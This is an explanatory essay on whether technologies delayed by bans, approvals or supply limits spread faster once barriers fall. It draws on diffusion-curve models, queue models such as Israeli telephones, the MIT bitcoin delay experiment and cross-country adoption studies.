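# Do delayed or restricted technologies spread faster once the barriers fall?

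## The question and how to measure an answer

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new product or technique among the people and firms that could use it. Governments often delay it by banning a product, taking years to approve it, forbidding its export or restricting the research behind it. Companies also delay it when they release a product in some countries and withhold it from others. Many of these barriers eventually fall, and what happens next depends on how the barrier affected demand. Demand may build up, so that buyers rush in once they can. The barrier may only postpone the start, so that the technology spreads as it would have anyway, some years late. Or it may destroy demand, because potential users settle on something else or suppliers give up on the market.

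Households that put off buying a car during a recession usually buy it later, but they don't make up for missed haircuts, as Beraja and Wolf (2021) point out in *Demand Composition and the Strength of Recoveries*. In the simplest version of their model, a fraction 1 − δ of the lost spending on durable goods returns in the next period, where δ is the share of the stock that wears out each period. None of the lost spending on services returns. US data fit this pattern. After interest-rate shocks, spending on durables fell and then rose above its normal level, while spending on services gradually returned to normal from below. Relative to the depth of the fall, the cumulative loss was 88% larger for services.

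Even if a rush comes, it can be brief. When China eased its pandemic restrictions, cinema and theatre ticket sales rose to 136% of the previous year's level and then fell to 56%, according to figures cited by William De Vijlder of the bank BNP Paribas.

However, people already knew and wanted cars and cinemas before the interruption. There may be no pent-up demand for a technology that was banned from its infancy, since few people have seen it work. To tell pent-up demand from an ordinary late start, we need to know how technologies spread without barriers.

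### The diffusion curve

A diffusion curve plots the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time. It is usually S-shaped: slow at first, then steep, then flat as it nears a ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))),

where y is the share of adopters in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, the year in which adoption reaches half its ceiling. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, list hybrid corn in American states, the antibiotic tetracycline among physicians in four cities and 22 manufacturing processes in Britain among the cases to which researchers have fitted S-shaped curves.

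The usual measure of the speed of diffusion is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives ln(y/(K − y)) = b(t − t₀). The left side equals −ln 9 at 10% of the ceiling and +ln 9 at 90%, so the time between the two is 2 ln 9 / b, or roughly 4.4 divided by the growth rate. The choice of 10% and 90% is a convention. Levinson, in *The 'b's' Knees* (2026), shows that the common alternative of 15% to 85% gives a duration about a fifth shorter for the same curve. Durations from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same window.

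The American canal network took 31 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its final size, railways 55 and surfaced roads 64, according to Grübler in *Time for a Change* (1996). By the same 10%-to-90% measure, cars replaced horses on American roads in only 12 years. Grübler attributes this to the short working lives of horses and cars, which owners had to replace every ten to twelve years anyway.

The effect of a ban depends a good deal on why the curve is S-shaped. In epidemic models, people adopt a technology once they learn of it from someone who already uses it. If a ban leaves a country with no users, nobody learns, and adoption starts from the bottom when the ban ends. In probit models, possible users differ in their costs and gains, and each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for them. Costs may keep falling during the ban, so more and more people would buy if they could. These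 people are the pent-up demand, and they adopt as soon as the ban ends. Most real technologies probably involve both processes. The Bass model, a standard tool of marketing research, combines imitation with adoption that does not depend on earlier users.

The logistic curve is a simplification. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 historical growth curves and found them systematically lopsided, with the fastest growth a little before the halfway point. He also found that standard methods underestimate the ceiling when given only the early part of a curve, even as much as the first 30%. Anyone who fits a curve to the first few years after a ban ends is therefore liable to conclude too soon that the ban did permanent damage.

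Counting adopters also doesn't show how much they use a technology. A company where one worker uses a machine counts the same as one where everyone does. Comin and Mestieri report in the same chapter that when researchers also measured intensity of use, the logistic curve fitted badly in 53% of 3,921 pairs of technology and country, often because the ceiling kept rising.

### What can happen after a barrier falls

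Suppose everyone in two similar places will eventually adopt a technology. In place A it goes on sale in year 0 and reaches 50% of possible users in year 6. In place B a ban keeps it out until year 5. If adoption in B then follows the same curve as in A, five years later, B reaches 50% in year 11. This is a parallel shift. If adoption in B is fast enough to make up some or all of the delay, there is catch-up. With full catch-up, B reaches 50% in year 6, the same year as A.

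The share of the delay recovered measures outcomes between those two. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the years B is still behind to the length of the barrier in years. If B reaches 50% in year 9, three years behind after a five-year ban, it has recovered 1 − 3/5, or 40%, of the delay.

| Outcome in place B | Year B reaches 50% | Years behind A | Share of the delay recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full catch-up | 6 | 0 | 100% |
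| Partial catch-up | 9 | 3 | 40% |
| Parallel shift | 11 | 5 | 0% |
| Slower than the ordinary course | 13 | 7 | −40% |
| Lasting loss, with a ceiling below 50% | never | no end | no value |

Catch-up is a demanding standard. Suppose A's curve is logistic and takes eight years to go from 10% to 90%. By the time the ban ends in year 5, A has reached 37%. For B to join A's curve at once, about a third of all possible users would have to be waiting to buy, and suppliers would have to be able to serve them. Without that waiting demand, B would have to gain in one year the share of users that A gained in six. Even the 40% case requires a growth rate one and a half times A's. Because the measure divides by the length of the barrier, the same two years saved would be only 20% of a ten-year ban.

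The answer can depend on the adoption level at which we measure. Adoption can surge and then slump when the people who were waiting buy at once and few others follow. If B reaches 30% adoption in year 6 but 50% only in year 11, it has recovered about 70% of the delay at 30% adoption and none of it at 50%.

A single measurement can also miss a lasting loss, where adoption stays below the level it would have reached without the barrier. A place that stops at 70% when it would otherwise have reached 90% may still pass the 50% mark on time, so the ceiling needs checking separately. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates delay from lasting loss in data for 139 countries. In their model, a late arrival moves a country's adoption curve sideways, while continuing obstacles, such as taxes on a technology or a shortage of roads for cars,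 lower it. A barrier that falls completely should leave only the sideways shift, but one that leaves behind hostile rules or a lack of trained staff and suppliers can also lower the curve.

All of this depends on A being a fair comparison, and countries lag one another even without a ban. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) counted how many years earlier the United States had last used a technology as intensively as another country did. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Suppose B would have trailed A by two years without the ban and reaches 50% in year 11. The ban then accounts for only three of the five years between them, so B has recovered 40% of the delay, whereas the raw comparison shows no recovery.

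### Three meanings of "faster"

Legal adoption during a ban is about zero, so any growth afterwards is an acceleration, even if the ban only delayed the adoption curve without changing its shape. People who say that a technology spread faster after a ban often mean only that it spread faster than before, which is nearly always true and almost uninformative.

A stronger claim is that the technology spread faster than it did among early starters the same number of years after launch. In the example, B passes this test if it reaches 50% four years after the ban ends, since A needed six years from its own start. Comin and colleagues make a similar comparison for national income, matching countries by their starting level instead of by calendar year. Ireland was 56 years behind the United States in income per head in 1950 and 13 years behind in 2000, so it achieved in 50 years the income growth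 that had taken the United States 93.

The strongest claim is that the technology spread fast enough to close the gap. That gap has to be measured in years, because a gap in percentage points can shrink even when a place has recovered none of its delay. Under a pure parallel shift, with the same curves as before, A is at 94% in year 11 and B is at 50%, a gap of 44 points. Five years later the gap is under six points, because almost nobody in A is left to adopt the technology. B grows much faster than A in those years, so a chart would appear to show it catching up, but it still reaches every level exactly five years after A did.

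### What can pass for pent-up demand

If B spreads faster than A did at the same age, the cause may be buyers who wanted B earlier and couldn't get it. At least three other things can produce much the same curve.

The most common reason that delayed technologies spread faster is probably the latecomer advantage. Places that start late get a product that is already better, cheaper and better understood. Grübler describes how the United States began adopting cars rapidly around 1910, Britain in 1930 and Japan only in the 1950s. Cars spread faster in the countries that started later, though a ban isn't needed to explain any of these delays. The later starters also ended lower, with about 600 cars per thousand people in the United States, 400 in Britain and 300 in Japan when he wrote, so faster spread did not mean they fully caught up. Better products seem to be part of the reason for the faster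 spread. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) found that products from faster-improving fields of technology spread more quickly. Existing infrastructure also helps. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) attributes the unprecedented speed at which the newest technologies have spread to the global digital network already in place.

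Comparing places that lifted a barrier with places that started equally late without one separates pent-up demand from a latecomer advantage. If the technology spread just as fast in both, the barrier did not speed up adoption by building up demand. Timing also helps, because pent-up demand produces a burst on opening that fades as that demand runs out, whereas a better product should make the whole adoption curve steeper.

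Hidden use is harder to detect because it distorts the official statistics. People often go on using a banned product, but statisticians count them only once it becomes legal. If a fifth of B's possible users had the product illegally all along, the official curve jumps from zero to 20% in the first legal year even though nobody has changed their behaviour. The ban also delayed adoption by less than its official length, so the share of the delay recovered is overestimated. Researchers can correct for hidden use with evidence that does not depend on legal sales, such as anonymous surveys, seizures or physical tests.

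Finally, the price may fall at the same time as the barrier. *Understanding the householder solar panel consumer* (2023) reports that government incentives for solar panels shrank in 2013 and 2014, yet households earned back their investment sooner because the price per installed kilowatt had dropped. If a government had lifted a ban on panels in those years, the policy change would have appeared to bring in buyers who came because of the lower price. A comparison with places where the price fell but the rules stayed the same would separate the two effects.

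### Kinds of barrier

A barrier's effect on demand also depends on where it applies. A ban on sale stops buyers in one place while people elsewhere go on using the product, so would-be users may see it abroad and want it, or buy it illegally. Late approval, as with a new medicine, leaves a producer with a finished product and reason to prepare for launch, which makes a queue of buyers more likely. An export control stops sales across a border but not in the home market, and it gives foreign customers a reason to develop a substitute. If they succeed, they may no longer need the original producer when the control ends.

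A limit on research is different because it can stop a product from ever existing. Following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, Grübler distinguishes invention (the first proof that something can work), innovation (its first practical use) and diffusion (its spread). Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor demonstrated controlled nuclear fission in 1942. A commercial plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began supplying power sixteen years later, and reactors spread only after that. Across several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries, the step from invention to innovation typically took 15 to 40 years.

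A ban on an existing product delays the last of these stages in one place, while engineers elsewhere continue to improve the product. When the ban ends, the improved version arrives, and the diffusion curve describes how it spreads. When a restriction stops the research itself, there may be no product to adopt when it ends. Progress then depends on whether researchers, funds and ideas are still available, and on whether the inputs to research improved during the pause. Better inputs can leave an overhang, a gap between the technology's current state and what those inputs would allow. A rush of new adopters and a rush of new discoveries are separate events, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

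## What models of waiting customers predict, and an experiment on delay

How many people rush to buy a product after a ban ends depends on how many came to want it during the ban. That number can't be measured from sales, because the product wasn't on sale. Marketing researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. Manufacturers often launch products that they can't make fast enough, and they need to know how waiting affects demand. The researchers' models apply to bans with little change, since a ban is a shortage in which nobody gets the product. A bitcoin experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adds direct evidence on how people respond to a technology that reaches them late.

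### The Bass model

Nearly all of this work builds on the model that Bass (1969) tested on eleven consumer durables. Let m be the number of people who will eventually adopt a product and N the number who have adopted it so far. The rate of new adoption is

dN/dt = p(m − N) + (q/m)·N·(m − N).

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which the m − N people who haven't yet adopted do so on their own, for example after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of people who already have the product. That influence grows with the share of the market that has adopted, N/m. If F is that share, the equation has the solution

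F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t)).

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) collected 213 applications of models of this kind in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*. Patil's *Optimal Production and Sales Plans for a New Product* gives the averages as p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, the people who haven't yet adopted do so at a rate of 3% a year at launch and 22% a year (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5) once half the market has the product. Adoption reaches 33% after five years and 50% after about six and a half, and takes nine and a half years to go from 10% to 90%.

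These averages probably overstate how fast new products spread, because most of the past data come from innovations that succeeded (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, *The Bass Model*). Averages for p range from 0.0007 to 0.03, according to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, so an example with p = 0.03 has unusually many people who adopt without prompting. Muller and Peres note in *Innovation Diffusion* that people in Bass's model start to influence one another as soon as the product goes on sale, whereas real products often sell slowly for a while before sales take off. A product may have the same slow start after a ban is lifted.

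### Adding a queue

In Bass's model, anyone who decides to buy gets the product at once. Jain, Mahajan and Muller (1991), in *Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Restrictions*, separated the decision from the delivery. In their version a person applies for the product, joins a queue and becomes an adopter only when the product arrives. If A is the number of people waiting, the two equations are

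dA/dt = (p + (q₁/m)·A + (q₂/m)·N)·(m − A − N) − c·A

dN/dt = c·A.

The m − A − N people who haven't yet applied can still join the queue. As before, p is the rate at which they do so on their own. The coefficient q₂, which corresponds to Bass's q, is the influence of people who have the product, and q₁ is the influence of people who are still waiting. The supply coefficient, c, is the rate at which suppliers serve the queue, so the average wait is 1/c years. People who receive the product move from A to N, which is why c·A appears in both equations. Under a total ban, c = 0, so people can join the queue but nobody can receive the product.

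The coefficient q₁ matters most during a ban, because there are no adopters to influence anyone. If q₁ is positive, waiting people make others want the product, perhaps by talking about it. If it is zero, they have no effect on others, and if it is negative, they put others off, for instance by complaining about the wait. Jain and colleagues allow q₁ to take either sign, while p and q₂ can't fall below zero.

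Adding the two equations gives the growth of total demand, Z = A + N. The term c·A cancels, leaving

dZ/dt = (p + (q₁/m)·A + (q₂/m)·N)·(m − Z).

If waiting people influence others as much as adopters do (q₁ = q₂), it no longer matters how many people in Z are waiting and how many have the product. The equation reduces to Bass's, so demand grows during a ban just as it would have without one. When the ban ends, everyone who would have had the product by then is in the queue. If suppliers can serve them all immediately, the country in theory catches up fully. This result assumes that people who have never used a product promote it as effectively as its owners would.

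### A worked example: a five-year ban

Take a market with p = 0.03 and q₂ = 0.38, and suppose that a ban lasts five years. With c and N both at zero, the queue grows according to

dA/dt = (p + (q₁/m)·A)·(m − A).

If those waiting spread the word as adopters would (q₁ = 0.38), the queue on opening day holds 33% of the market. If they say nothing (q₁ = 0), it holds 14%, which is 1 − e^(−0.03 × 5). If they put others off as strongly as adopters would have attracted them (q₁ = −0.38), it holds about 7% and can never exceed 8%, however long the ban lasts, because at that size the discouragement cancels out p.

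Suppose also that suppliers serve the whole queue on opening day. The market then follows Bass's ordinary curve, starting from the share the queue had reached. An unrestricted market reaches 14% in 2.8 years. A market that opens after five years with a 14% queue therefore recovers 57% of the delay on opening day and stays 2.2 years behind at every later level of adoption.

| Behaviour during the ban | Queue on opening day | Years from the start of the ban to 50% adoption | Share of the delay recovered |
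|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting people attract others as adopters would | 33% | 6.6 | 100% |
| Waiting people have no influence | 14% | 8.7 | 57% |
| Waiting people put others off equally strongly | 7% | 9.9 | 33% |
| Nobody wants the product until it is legal | 0% | 11.6 | 0% |

Even with discouraging word of mouth, the market recovers a third of the delay, because p stays at its normal value throughout the ban and some people still decide on their own that they want the product. A ban may well reduce p, since companies have little reason to advertise a product they can't sell. If p falls by half during the ban and waiting people have no influence, the queue is only 7% of the market and the share of the delay recovered drops from 57% to 35%. If p falls to zero, nobody queues and the adoption curve shifts later by the full length of the ban.

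Longer bans also leave a country further behind. After ten years with a silent queue, 26% of the market is waiting, but an unrestricted market would have reached 81%. The country is then 5.7 years behind, having recovered 43% of the ten-year delay. The gap widens because the queue grows by at most 3% of the market a year, while unrestricted adoption speeds up as more people have the product.

### Telephones in Israel

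Jain and colleagues fitted their model to Israeli telephones from 1949 to 1987. One supplier controlled all installations, and applicants outnumbered new lines throughout the period. The supplier installed about 44,000 lines a year between 1969 and 1979. By 1987 it had raised this to 105,000, and the queue was shrinking. Jain and colleagues predicted that at that rate the queue would disappear by the end of 1989.

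Jain and colleagues estimated the influence of people with telephones, q₂, at 0.26 and the influence of people still waiting, q₁, at −0.31. Their supply coefficient of 0.273 implies an average wait of 3.7 years. They concluded that waiting applicants spread negative information and so discouraged others from applying.

The standard error of q₁ is 0.13, so the plausible range runs from roughly −0.57 to −0.05. The influence was probably negative, but its size is quite uncertain. Alternatively, people who knew that a line took nearly four years to arrive may have thought it pointless to apply, even if nobody had complained to them. They would still have wanted a telephone, and many would presumably have applied once the wait shortened. The estimate could therefore reflect demand that the queue either destroyed or only hid.

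Israel also differed from a country with a ban because many Israelis already had telephones, and their example drew in new applicants. Very few people applied without that influence (p was only 0.0027). With these estimates, a total ban of any length would have left a queue of less than 1% of the market. This suggests that a ban on a product nobody has used yet builds up much less demand than a shortage of a familiar one.

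Queues like Israel's were common. According to 1999 figures cited by Islam and Fiebig (2001) in *Modelling the Development of Supply-Restricted Telecommunications Markets*, about 50 million people were on official waiting lists for telephones, with an average wait of two years. More than 100 countries still had such lists. Islam and Fiebig applied the same kind of model, with separate stages for applying for and receiving a telephone, to 46 of those countries.

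Slow supply can undo most of the catch-up even when demand is strong. In the most favourable case for the five-year ban, a third of the market is waiting on opening day. If suppliers then serve the queue only as fast as Israel's did, adoption takes 10.2 years from the start of the ban to reach 50%, and the country recovers about a quarter of the delay instead of all of it. Adoption rises by a steady 9 or 10 percentage points a year for the first five years, with no burst of sales despite the large pent-up demand. A missing burst is therefore weak evidence against pent-up demand unless we know that supply was adequate.

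Supply limits also change the shape of the sales curve. In simulations by Jain and colleagues, annual sales rose slowly to a late peak and then fell quickly, and this pattern grew stronger as q₁ decreased. A researcher who saw only the slow early years might mistake limited supply for weak demand.

### When people stop waiting

Israelis who wanted a telephone had no other supplier to turn to. Ho, Savin and Terwiesch (2002), in *Managing Demand and Sales Dynamics in New Product Diffusion Under Supply Constraint*, studied markets in which customers have alternatives and may give up. If W is the number of people waiting, the number who have given up, L, grows according to

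dL/dt = l·W.

Here l is the rate at which people leave the queue, so they wait 1/l years on average before they give up. In this model, people who leave never return, and people in the queue don't influence others, as when q₁ = 0.

If some people give up waiting during the five-year ban, part of the delay becomes a lasting loss. As before, 14% of the market has wanted the product at some point by opening day. If people give up after ten years on average, 11% of the market is still waiting and 3% has gone for good. If they give up after two years, 5% is waiting and 9% has gone. In the second case adoption can never exceed 91%, and it reaches 50% after 11 years, so the country recovers only 12% of the delay. This probably overestimates the loss for most products, because some of the people who gave up would buy once the product was easy to get. But it seems realistic where the substitute is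 expensive and lasts many years.

Ho and colleagues also prove that shortages end sooner when customers are less patient. A queue that clears soon after a ban may therefore mean that suppliers coped well, or that many would-be customers had lost interest. Early sales can look much the same in both cases, but adoption levels off lower if customers lost interest.

In the model by Jain and colleagues, suppliers deliver more units as the queue gets longer. Ho and colleagues object that this suits a service company, which can hire more workers, but not a manufacturer, whose factory has a fixed capacity. The queue after a ban can therefore be a serious problem for a manufacturer. Bass's model gives the highest annual sales in an unrestricted market as m(p + q)²/4q, which is about 11% of the market in the worked example. A factory built for that peak would need 15 months to serve a queue of 14%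 of the market, and three years to serve a queue of 33%.

Ho and colleagues show that a company with limited capacity may earn more by postponing its launch to build up stock, especially when word of mouth is strong. They mention that Nintendo delayed its GameCube console for this reason, and they blame the failure of Sega's Dreamcast console partly on a lack of stock at launch. Producers facing a ban can also build up stock if they know when the ban will end and are allowed to manufacture in the meantime. If it ends without warning or also covers production, they will have no stock to fill the first orders. A ban's end date and scope could therefore matter as much for catch-up as the number of people waiting.

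### When scarcity attracts buyers

The opposite of the Israeli result is also possible. Patil uses "hype effect" for scarcity that makes people buy sooner and "retarding effect" for scarcity that discourages them. In the notation of Jain and colleagues, hype means that q₁ is larger than q₂, so people waiting for the product promote it more than people who own it. With q₁ = 0.5 and the other values as before, 43% of the market would be waiting after five years. If suppliers could serve them all, adoption would reach 50% after 5.7 years, nearly a year earlier than without the ban.

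There is some evidence that scarcity makes products more attractive. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 estimates from 131 studies and found that signs of limited availability generally increase people's intention to buy. *An Empirical Analysis of Scarcity Strategies in the Automobile Industry* (Balachander, Liu and Stock, 2009) found that consumers in the American car market preferred cars that were relatively scarce when they were introduced. The data best fitted the theory that manufacturers use scarcity to signal quality, and gave less support to the theory that shortages cause a buying frenzy.

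This evidence doesn't transfer easily to bans. Shops create scarcity for days or weeks, while bans last years. An intention to buy is also weaker evidence than a purchase. If scarcity works because buyers see it as a signal of quality from the manufacturer, a ban shouldn't have the same effect, because the government imposed it. A ban may even signal that the product is dangerous. In the studies that Barton and colleagues combined, limited supply worked best when the product was an experience, while practical goods benefited most from signs that other people were buying them, which a ban removes.

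The models allow almost any outcome, from a lasting loss to overtaking a country that never had a ban, depending on coefficients that researchers have rarely measured. The Israeli estimate is one of the few measurements, and it covers one product in one country.

### The MIT bitcoin experiment

Experiments on diffusion are rare. Researchers usually can't observe what would have happened if a technology had arrived at a different time, as marketing professor Avi Goldfarb noted in MIT News' *Bitcoin study*. Catalini and Tucker (2016), in *Seeding the S-Curve?*, could do so because they randomized who received a technology first.

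In 2014 the MIT Bitcoin Club raised money from alumni to offer every undergraduate at the university $100 in bitcoin. Of the 4,494 undergraduates, 3,108 joined a waiting list, opened a digital wallet and answered a survey within the five days allowed. About half, chosen at random, received their bitcoin in early November, and the rest received it two weeks later. The organisers had told students only that the bitcoin would come soon, and they didn't explain why some people got it first.

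Catalini and Tucker classified the first 777 students on the waiting list, a quarter of the total, as natural early adopters. The survey supported this choice, because these students were more likely than others to be top programmers, to have released a mobile app and to use new payment services. Since every participant received bitcoin, the researchers measured rejection instead of adoption, by checking whether students converted their bitcoin into dollars within two weeks of receiving it. The data came from wallet providers and the blockchain, the public ledger of bitcoin transactions.

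| Share who cashed out within two weeks | Received bitcoin first | Received it two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (777 students) | 10.8% | 18.3% |
| Other students (2,331 students) | 9.8% | 9.6% |

The delay made no difference to ordinary students, but it raised the rate of cashing out among early adopters by more than two thirds. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. It amounts to about 30 people, with roughly 390 early adopters in each group. Across all students, the delay raised the share who cashed out from about 10% to about 12%.

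The effect was concentrated in the first days. Catalini and Tucker compared how much the delay changed the odds of cashing out for early adopters with how much it changed them for other students. The ratio was 5.5 on the day the bitcoin arrived, 2.0 within two weeks and 1.6 within four weeks. But the early adopters who had waited kept cashing out faster than the rest. About 90% of them still held bitcoin in the days after they received it, and roughly 60% did after six months.

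The researchers considered several other explanations:

- **Need for money.** Students who were short of cash might have signed up early and then become more desperate during the wait. But the effect was at least as strong among students who had a credit card or a summer internship.
- **Transfers to existing wallets.** Experienced users might have moved their bitcoin elsewhere without selling it. The effect persisted among students who were new to bitcoin.
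- **Better knowledge of the price.** Early adopters might have used the two weeks to learn when to sell. On average, they didn't sell at better prices than other students.

Catalini and Tucker think that early adopters value being first because they enjoy exclusive access or see being first as part of their identity. If so, the delay should matter most where it is most visible. They found a strong effect in small dormitories, where students would have noticed who already had bitcoin, a weaker one in large dormitories, and no clear effect among students who lived off campus. The effect also appeared stronger in dormitories with few other early adopters, where an early adopter would stand out more.

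This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Only 532 participants lived in small dormitories, so perhaps 130 of them were early adopters. The estimated odds ratio for small dormitories was 4.3, but values between about 1.3 and 15 are consistent with the data. The difference between small dormitories and off-campus housing could also be due to chance, because both estimates are imprecise.

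### Effects on other students

Early adopters who left also seem to have influenced the people around them. Catalini and Tucker found that students who weren't early adopters gave up bitcoin faster in dormitories where an above-median share of early adopters had waited. The same pattern appeared among groups of friends, and it was stronger within small dormitories and among students on the same floor. By the end of the observation period (225 days, according to MIT News), the dormitories with more delayed early adopters had 45% fewer active users. A student counted as active after adding funds to the wallet, so this measures continued use as well as the decision not to sell.

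The direction of influence seems clear, at least for the early adopters. Those who had waited cashed out at a high rate even when none of their friends had, which suggests that they weren't just following others. Others may have followed the early adopters because they relied on them for help with a new technology. The 45% figure is less certain than the difference in the table because it compares groups of dormitories, and a campus has few dormitories. A single one with unusual residents could shift the figure considerably.

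The finding resembles a negative q₁ in the queue model, because people who had to wait reduced adoption by others. But Israeli applicants discouraged others while still waiting, if Jain and colleagues are right. At MIT, the effect came after early adopters had received the technology and rejected it. A long queue at launch can therefore bring fewer lasting users than its length suggests. Neither queue model includes this possibility, because in both, people who receive the product keep it.

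### Why the result may not apply to a general ban

Catalini and Tucker acknowledge that bitcoin was an unusual technology with no clear use at the time, and that MIT students are an unusual population. Students in dormitories see one another often, which may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment tested only one length of delay, and it measured whether people gave up a free gift, not whether they would pay for a product.

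For bans, the more important limit is that the students waited while their peers already had bitcoin. A general ban delays everyone. When regulators are slow to license mobile phone networks, for example, enthusiasts wait along with their neighbours, and can still be the first among the people they know to use the networks once they open. If early adopters left bitcoin because others had it before them, a general ban would not give them that reason to lose interest.

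The experiment had no group in which everyone waited, so it can't show how a general delay affects adoption. The closest evidence is that ordinary students were just as likely to keep their bitcoin after waiting the extra two weeks. This suggests a short wait does little harm by itself. It provides almost no evidence about a wait of several years, during which people can forget about a product or buy something else.

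People under a national ban may also compare themselves with people abroad. Muller and Peres attribute the latecomer advantage to word of mouth from countries that started earlier. To the extent that this is true, seeing others go first attracts more people than it discourages. Enthusiasts could still react differently from everyone else, as they did at MIT, and a national average would not show this.

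The MIT result applies more directly to barriers that let some people through before others, such as staged releases, licences for selected companies and exemptions for particular users. Catalini and Tucker give two commercial examples. Google alienated many software developers who had expected early access to its Glass headset by offering it to journalists and fashion influencers first. Some crowdfunding projects ran into trouble when ordinary customers received the product before the people who had paid for its development. By contrast, Google gave Gmail to about 1,000 chosen users in 2004 and let them invite others. Invitations to the free service sold for more than $150 on eBay.

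## Do countries that start late adopt faster?

The MIT students waited two weeks, but countries have often started using a technology years or decades after others. Several statistical studies have compared how fast it then spread, and it usually spreads faster in countries that start late. The reason could be pent-up demand or a latecomer advantage, which may include having less old equipment to replace.

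### Steel, telephones and looms

Perkins and Neumayer (2004), in *The international diffusion of new technologies*, studied three technologies that each replace an older one. Continuous casting lets steelmakers pour molten steel into an unbroken strand instead of separate ingots, which wastes less metal. Digital telephone lines replace analogue ones. Shuttleless looms weave faster than looms that carry the thread across on a shuttle. The samples ranged from 75 to 147 countries, with data up to 2001.

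For each country, Perkins and Neumayer counted the years from first use to "penetration", the point at which the new technology had largely taken over. They set this at 99.5% of lines for telephones and 97% of output for steel, because some specialty steel products still need ingots. For looms they chose only 50%, because new looms were expensive and many producers would keep their old ones for years. Lowering the loom threshold to 30% made little difference to the results.

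Many countries hadn't reached the threshold by 2001. A simple average of completion times would leave them out and make diffusion look faster than it was. Perkins and Neumayer avoided this with a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study survival. It estimates the hazard, which here is the chance that a country reaches the threshold in a given year if it hasn't done so already:

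ρ(t) = ρ₀(t) · e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

t is the number of years since first use, and ρ₀(t) is the baseline chance for all countries at that stage. The x's are characteristics of the country, such as its income or the year it started, and each β measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the chance. A country still short of the threshold in 2001 counts as having taken at least until then to reach it. The model doesn't assume that diffusion follows an S-curve or any other particular shape.

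Countries that started later had a higher chance of finishing in any given year, and so did countries with less of the old equipment when they started. The last two columns of the table show the coefficients as percentage changes in that chance.

| Technology | Threshold | Countries that reached it by 2001 | Effect of starting one year later | Effect of twice as much old equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
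| Continuous casting | 97% of steel output | 52 of 78 | +14% | −33% |
| Digital telephone lines | 99.5% of lines | 64 of 147 | +38% | −21% |
| Shuttleless looms | 50% of looms | 30 of 75 | +19% | −21% |

These effects remained when Perkins and Neumayer gave each of five income groups its own baseline, so the pattern isn't simply a contrast between rich and poor countries. Countries that traded more also tended to finish sooner, as did countries whose neighbours had adopted more. Foreign investment made no clear difference.

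The percentages compare the chance of finishing in a given year, so a 14% higher chance doesn't shorten the process by 14%. The table also doesn't show how many years of delay a late starter made up. Perkins and Neumayer warn that by the time developing countries have fully adopted one generation of technology, richer countries may have moved on to the next.

### Earlier marketing studies

Marketing researchers had already reported a similar pattern in 1991, when Takada and Jain found that consumer durables spread faster in Pacific Rim countries that got them later. Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary cited that result in *Global Diffusion of Technological Innovations* (2000) and looked for the same pattern in digital telephone switches across 162 countries between 1979 and 1993.

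Seventeen countries, including Gabon, Gambia and Jamaica, replaced their whole network as soon as they started. Another 133 started gradually, and only ten of those had finished when the data ended. Among the gradual adopters, countries that started later were more likely to finish in any given year. A large analogue network made full replacement slower, but it didn't delay the first trial.

The estimates imply that starting a year later shortens the switch by about 17%. A replacement that would have taken ten years would then take 8.3, so the country that started later would finish first. However, this estimate is based on only ten countries. When Dekimpe and colleagues counted 90% replacement as complete, 18 gradual adopters had finished and the implied reduction fell to about 12%.

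They also checked whether falling prices could explain why the chance of switching rose over time. The inflation-adjusted price of switches in the United States did not fall between 1986 and 1993. This makes falling prices a less likely explanation, although buyers elsewhere may have paid different prices and later switches may have been better. The agreement with Perkins and Neumayer on telephones is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies used data from the International Telecommunication Union.

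### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Economists measure when a country starts using a technology separately from how much it then uses. The adoption lag is the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country. Intensity of use is how much of the technology the country uses once it arrives, compared with rich countries and adjusted for income.

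Often nobody recorded when a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated the date from the shape of the diffusion curve. Use grows quickly just after arrival and more slowly later, so if growth is slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. The method doesn't work where the data begin after this early phase. Late arrival had different consequences in different places. According to a summary in the magazine *strategy+business*, Comin and Hobijn linked the rapid growth of Japan and the East Asian "tigers" to quick adoption of new technologies, while Latin American countries adopted the same technologies slowly.

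Comin and Mestieri applied the method to 25 technologies and found an average lag of 42 years. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag fell by about 1.1% in non-Western countries and 0.8% in Western ones. But non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones, and this gap was wider for newer inventions.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this analysis to 31 technologies, including mobile networks, solar power and electric cars. Average lags ranged from 117 years for spinning machinery invented in 1779 to two years for 4G mobile networks. Part of the decline in lags over time is inevitable, because a technology invented in 2009 can't yet have a lag of 40 years. But lags also shrank among much older inventions, so this can't explain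 the whole decline.

Fink and colleagues also found that the gap in intensity of use between developing and advanced economies widened for inventions made before 1990 and narrowed for later ones. However, the later inventions are only 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and the data count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. For mobile phones, personal computers and the internet, which date from 1973 to 1983, developing economies reached only 43% to 50% of the intensity of advanced ones. The narrowing may therefore reflect how quickly operators built networks in poorer countries, not how much people there used them.

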